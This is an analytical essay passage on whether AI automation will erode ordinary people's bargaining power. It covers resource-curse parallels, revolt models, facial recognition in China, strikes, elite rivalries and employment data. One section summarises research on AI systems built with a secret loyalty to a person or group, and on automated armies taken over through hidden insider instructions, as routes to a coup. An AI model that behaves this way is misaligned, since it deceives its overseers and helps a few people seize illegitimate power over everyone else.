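The oil comparison is less reliable than it looks. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that resource wealth may harm politics only in some places and only in some periods. Resources helped the United States and Canada to industrialise, and both stayed democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. A country that already has strong democratic institutions when the money arrives may therefore do much better than the comparison implies.

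Autocracies with similar resource wealth also treat their people very differently. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Oman built hospitals and schools, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states largely because they faced credible threats of revolt. If they are right, automation that removed rulers' fear of revolt would also remove a main reason for them to provide for their people.

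Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that automation would weaken these pressures. They say governments have served their people tolerably well both because people could vote and because governments needed them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments also avoid treating their security forces, or the communities those forces come from, too badly, because the forces might defect. Replacing the forces with machines would remove that limit, and machines might also let a government spot and stop unrest before it grew.

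Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone planning it. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to faster rivals, and a country that keeps a human army may fall behind its neighbours. They also think the owners could lose control too if AI systems ended up making most decisions.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that European elites shared power to prevent unrest. Carvalho argues that once machines do the work, the rich will have no material reason to support public schools, pensions or a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, employed or not).

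He gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. The family now sells cars, uses the profit to buy food and hire cleaners, and pays tax at almost every step. If robots became good enough, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow its food and run its house. It would then sell nothing and employ nobody, so the state would have very little to tax.

Carvalho also describes a strike in reverse, in which a few companies that supply much of the world's mental labour withdraw it from a country or business that displeases them. He presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. He also thinks the companies would have much less power if advanced AI became cheap enough for small organisations to run themselves, although elites would still not need workers.

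### Coups with few conspirators

A small group might also use AI to seize power directly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while one that relied on highly advanced AI might need only a few. Any conspirator may back out or warn the government, so a coup with fewer of them is easier to keep secret.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that this might happen if someone built AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person or group, according to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The systems would appear to respect the law while secretly working for that person or group. Because a whole workforce of AI systems can descend from a few originals, a handful of corrupted ones could spread the loyalty widely. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially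 if they have already replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them.

An automated army would be vulnerable in a similar way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, hidden instructions from insiders and cyberattacks as ways to take one over. In 1917 the Volynsky regiment talked neighbouring regiments into changing sides, but nobody could do that with machines that all followed the same hidden instruction.

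Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument that one could happen rests on plausible steps rather than past cases. But people who expect voters to share out the gains from AI need to take the possibility seriously, because a coup could happen before voters act.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is already some evidence that AI can weaken protest. In 2023 the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman published a study of facial recognition in China, using data mostly from the 2010s. As Carvalho summarises it, local governments responded to unrest by buying the technology, and the purchases reduced unrest and encouraged further innovation in surveillance. In a companion study, the same team found that China was exporting the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

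Protests usually die down by themselves, so a fall in unrest after a purchase would be weak evidence that the technology worked. Because people protest more in fine weather, Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much protest rose on fine days. It rose less in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though places that bought cameras may also have tightened control in other ways.

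The study covers local unrest in a country that already had a powerful police force, and human officers still made the arrests. The cameras also did not prevent much larger protests in November 2022, when crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the spread of the virus and economic damage had also made them hard to maintain.

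Surveillance probably works mainly by removing the protection of being in a large crowd. In the earlier free-riding example, people who joined a revolt faced a 1% chance of prison, which made their expected cost 5 coins. If cameras raise that chance to 20% by identifying more people, the expected cost becomes 100 coins, and far fewer people will join.

A basic income could make the problem worse. A government that paid for everyone's food and rent could stop paying anyone it identified on camera at a protest. Chinese officials had similar power during the famine of 1959–61, when they controlled the communal canteens.

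### More to gain from revolt, but less chance of winning

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that every revolt succeeds, so it needs a small change to account for machines that defend the elite. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from their paper.

Let p be the chance that a revolt succeeds, m the share of the economy that survives it, and s the share of all income that the poor already receive. If failed rebels end up with nothing, the poor as a group gain from revolt when:

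p × m > s

In the society of 100 people, the poor ninety receive 27% of the income. If 35% of the economy would survive a revolt, revolting raises their expected income only if the chance of success is above 0.27 ÷ 0.35, or about 77%. If machines took most of their work and their share fell to 5%, the required chance would drop to 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or about 14%, so a revolt that was too risky before automation could become reasonable.

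| The poor's share of income | Chance needed if 10% of the economy survives | If 35% survives | If 70% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Revolt never pays | 77% | 39% |
| 15% | Revolt never pays | 43% | 21% |
| 5% | 50% | 14% | 7% |

More of an automated economy might also survive the fall of a government than in the past, because machines don't flee or stop work. But the owners might be able to lock or disable the machines remotely, leaving the rebels with useless equipment. In most countries, rebels may be unable to seize the most valuable machines, because the leading AI companies and many of their data centres are abroad. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that it makes no difference to a country's own inequality whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains.

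The formula also gives the smallest concession that would prevent a revolt, which is to raise the poor's share of income to p × m. If the poor have 5% of income and a 20% chance of success, the elite must raise their share to 7%. If automated police cut that chance to 5%, p × m falls below 2%. The poor already have more than that, so the elite concedes nothing. Automation gives the poor a stronger motive to revolt, but automated force may leave them too little chance of winning for the elite to fear them.

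A rich society could also keep the peace with a small share of its income. If automation makes the economy ten times larger, a 7% share gives each of the ninety about 7.8 coins, compared with the 3 they have now. In the formula, that share leaves them just as ready to revolt as it would if the economy had not grown. Real people might be much less willing to risk a comfortable life, and the elite would still keep 93% of the income. This could be peaceful and far better than poverty, but the ninety would depend on the owners' continued willingness to pay.

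Like the original model, this version ignores free-riding, which would make revolt less likely at every point in the table.

### Voters and strikers during the transition

No economy will become fully automated overnight, and people will keep some of their power during the transition. The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in May 2026, that voters might even prevent an economic boom that would shut them out.

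Hall guesses that a serious backlash will begin in the United States if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. Recent estimates suggest each extra point of unemployment loses the president's party about one point of the vote, so a two-point rise could decide a close election. The reaction could spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their friends and neighbours. Hall admits the two-point threshold is arbitrary. The vote estimates come from ordinary recessions, when jobs and output fall together, and voters might react differently if unemployment rose while output soared.

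He is sceptical of AI companies' published plans for sharing wealth because he thinks lasting social contracts come from conflict. Franklin Roosevelt designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist senator Huey Long was attracting a large following. If the companies drafted a bargain before the people affected had organised, it would be an opening offer that those people could reject.

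Workers who are still needed can also bargain over automation before it happens. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, gives two American examples. Screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Dockworkers struck in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries they had asked for. Both groups had leverage because the studios and ports could not yet run without them. If that changes, they will depend on courts and politicians to protect what they won.

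### Lawyers, programmers and shareholders

Peter Turchin's theory gives another reason to expect trouble during the transition, because AI threatens many of the good positions that educated people compete for. Disappointed professionals can lead revolts, and Robespierre and Lenin both trained as lawyers. The United States had about 1.5 lawyers for every 1,000 people in 1970 and about 4 by 2010, so competition among them was growing well before AI could draft contracts.

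Automation could also raise the other two parts of the index. Mass discontent would increase if wages lagged far behind output. Government finances could suffer because, by Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. If half of those taxes disappeared and nothing replaced them, the American government would lose about a third of its income at a time when many more people needed help.

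But some professionals who lost income from work would gain income from their shares. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, find that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for both earnings from work and income from capital. That proportion has grown since the early 1980s. In Mexico it is below 1%. Suppose a surgeon earns 300,000 coins a year from work and 100,000 from investments. If AI ends her salary but raises her investment income to 350,000, she is poorer than before but still has good reason to oppose a tax on capital. A recent graduate with debts and no shares has no such reason. Turchin's disappointed elite may therefore be younger and poorer than their profession as a whole, with less money to fund a revolt.

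### Owners with rival interests

The owners of the machines may also disagree about redistribution. A company that sells expensive goods to ordinary people needs customers with money, so it may want redistribution even if it doesn't fear revolt. Saint-Paul models this conflict in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025).

In his model, people buy necessities first and add luxuries as their income allows. AI replaces all skilled workers, so the middle class and the market for many luxuries disappear. Suppose everyone now earns 10 coins from unskilled work, and each good sells for 1 coin and costs half a coin to make. People can afford the ten most necessary goods. A one-third tax on profits would pay for a basic income of 2 coins, so they could afford twelve. The maker of the first good, bread, would lose a third of his profit and gain no customers,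 while the maker of the twelfth, televisions, would go from having no mass market to selling one to everybody.

If a single owner controls policy, he chooses a tax just high enough for people to afford his product. If the state can't collect that much, he would rather restrict AI to preserve the middle class. If owners instead compete by lobbying, makers of necessities can outbid makers of luxuries because they sell to everyone and so have more at stake. When lobbying also determines the tax rate, they can keep redistribution at zero.

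A divided elite therefore doesn't guarantee that the poor will gain, even in a model designed to explore that possibility. Saint-Paul's model also assumes that unskilled work still exists. If nobody earned a wage, owners who wanted customers could still favour a basic income, but they would have to fund all of their customers' spending themselves. They could instead give up on the mass market and trade with one another.

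Owners may also lose their wealth to the people who command the forces that protect them. Rome's senators bought up land and made many free farmers dependent on them, but they relied on soldiers from outside their class, and military rulers eventually displaced them in the west. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and a state company later acquired most of his oil business. Owning AI companies in 2026 may therefore not guarantee a place in the elite of 2050.

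Conflicts between elites could still leave everyone else with nothing. Velasco's officers in Peru gave land to peasants partly to ruin rival landowners and partly to win the peasants' support. A ruler with an automated economy and army might seize a rival's data centres to ruin him, but would have much less need to win public support.

### How far automation has gone

Companies are adopting AI quickly, but its effect on jobs has so far been limited. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. In the same month, the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier.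 But the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

AI may already be hurting young workers' job prospects. In an August 2026 update of their research on American jobs, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. AI is a plausible cause of the gap, though probably not the only one. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that unemployment among recent American graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and that other researchers attribute this partly to a growing supply of graduates.

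Forecasts of AI's effect on unemployment over the next few years differ widely. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected only about 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, though they thought many people might leave the labour force and so not count as unemployed. Hall guesses that unemployment at Amodei's levels would cause a political upheaval, while the level the economists expected might not even start a backlash.

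The arguments about an elite that needs nobody also depend on automation continuing until little human work remains. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. The objection is fair, because strikes, laws, wars or electricity shortages could slow that progress. But an interruption would protect people's bargaining power permanently only if it lasted or left them with important work to do.

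### Fear without revolt

Many Americans are afraid of AI, but few treat it as their main political concern. *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (Wooldridge, 2026) cites one poll in which 66% of voters feared AI and another in which 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28% two years earlier. Hall cites an April 2026 Fox News poll that asked people to name the most important issue in their own words. No more than 1% can have named AI.

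The most effective opposition so far has been local. By Wooldridge's count, residents blocked or stalled 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion in total, during 2025. They succeeded in both conservative and progressive areas. Many objected to the water and electricity the buildings would use, and Hall mentions the argument that the movement is more about unwanted construction than AI. The movement has stopped some investment but has not transferred any of the industry's wealth to the public.

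State legislators have also been cautious. Hall reviewed three years of state bills on AI and found that most of those about work dealt with employee surveillance or automated hiring and firing. None prepared for mass unemployment or proposed radical redistribution. Still, politicians who disagree on much else, such as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative senator Josh Hawley, now sound alike on the dangers of AI.

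Wooldridge expects AI to produce rebellions on an unprecedented scale if governments handle it badly. The present evidence doesn't support a prediction that strong. The Swing riots began when labourers faced a winter without work, and few people have yet suffered a comparable loss from AI, so the public's calm in 2026 is weak evidence of how people would respond to such a loss.

The United States also enters this period with highly concentrated wealth. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that this will make the harms of AI worse than they would have been in the more equal America of the 1950s, because a few billionaires already have so much influence over policy. He leaves open the possibility that AI will provoke a political reaction against these billionaires.

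### Which jobs go first

People will keep some leverage as long as the elite needs them to produce things or to control other people. AI has advanced furthest in office work, but people still build data centres, repair power lines, drive most lorries, harvest fruit and care for the sick. In policing and war, software can recognise faces and help select targets, and drones can carry out attacks. But people still patrol the streets, guard prisons, supply and repair the drones, and give the orders.

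Growiec and colleagues suggest that physical work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. In that case, many office workers would lose their jobs while most soldiers and police officers were still human. Those ordered to fire on a crowd of unemployed office workers might have brothers and sisters in it. A small number of electricians and data-centre technicians could also have the kind of power that Iran's oil workers had in 1978. The elite would have good reason to make concessions during this period.

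The outlook is much worse if guards become cheap before workers become unnecessary. In the earlier sugar estate example, resistance left the owner a yearly profit of 2 coins per forced worker, compared with the 4 he could make per paid worker. If machines cut the cost of guarding each worker from 3 coins to half a coin, he would make 4.5 coins per forced worker. Sabotage would still cost him money, but not enough to make him bargain.

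Perhaps the most likely order is that AI takes over surveillance at about the same time as office work, and well before robots can make arrests, because watching camera footage and reading messages are mental tasks. A government would then know who was organising a protest but would still need people to stop it. Those people would have considerable power, and the government might spend much of its new wealth keeping them loyal, as Bahrain's monarchy did with its soldiers.

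If people's bargaining power is temporary, what they obtain while they have it matters. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals and conclude that taxes on wages will matter less and less, because most income will eventually go to whoever owns the computers and robots. They favour giving everyone a share of that capital, or paying a basic income out of taxes on it. Its ownership is now extremely uneven. They cite American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

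A share of the capital may be safer than a payment that a government can cut in its next budget, because the government would have to openly seize property to take the share away. But the share is only as secure as the courts and police who enforce ownership. Chinese peasants owned the plots they received in the early 1950s, and within a few years the government that had handed out the land took it back.
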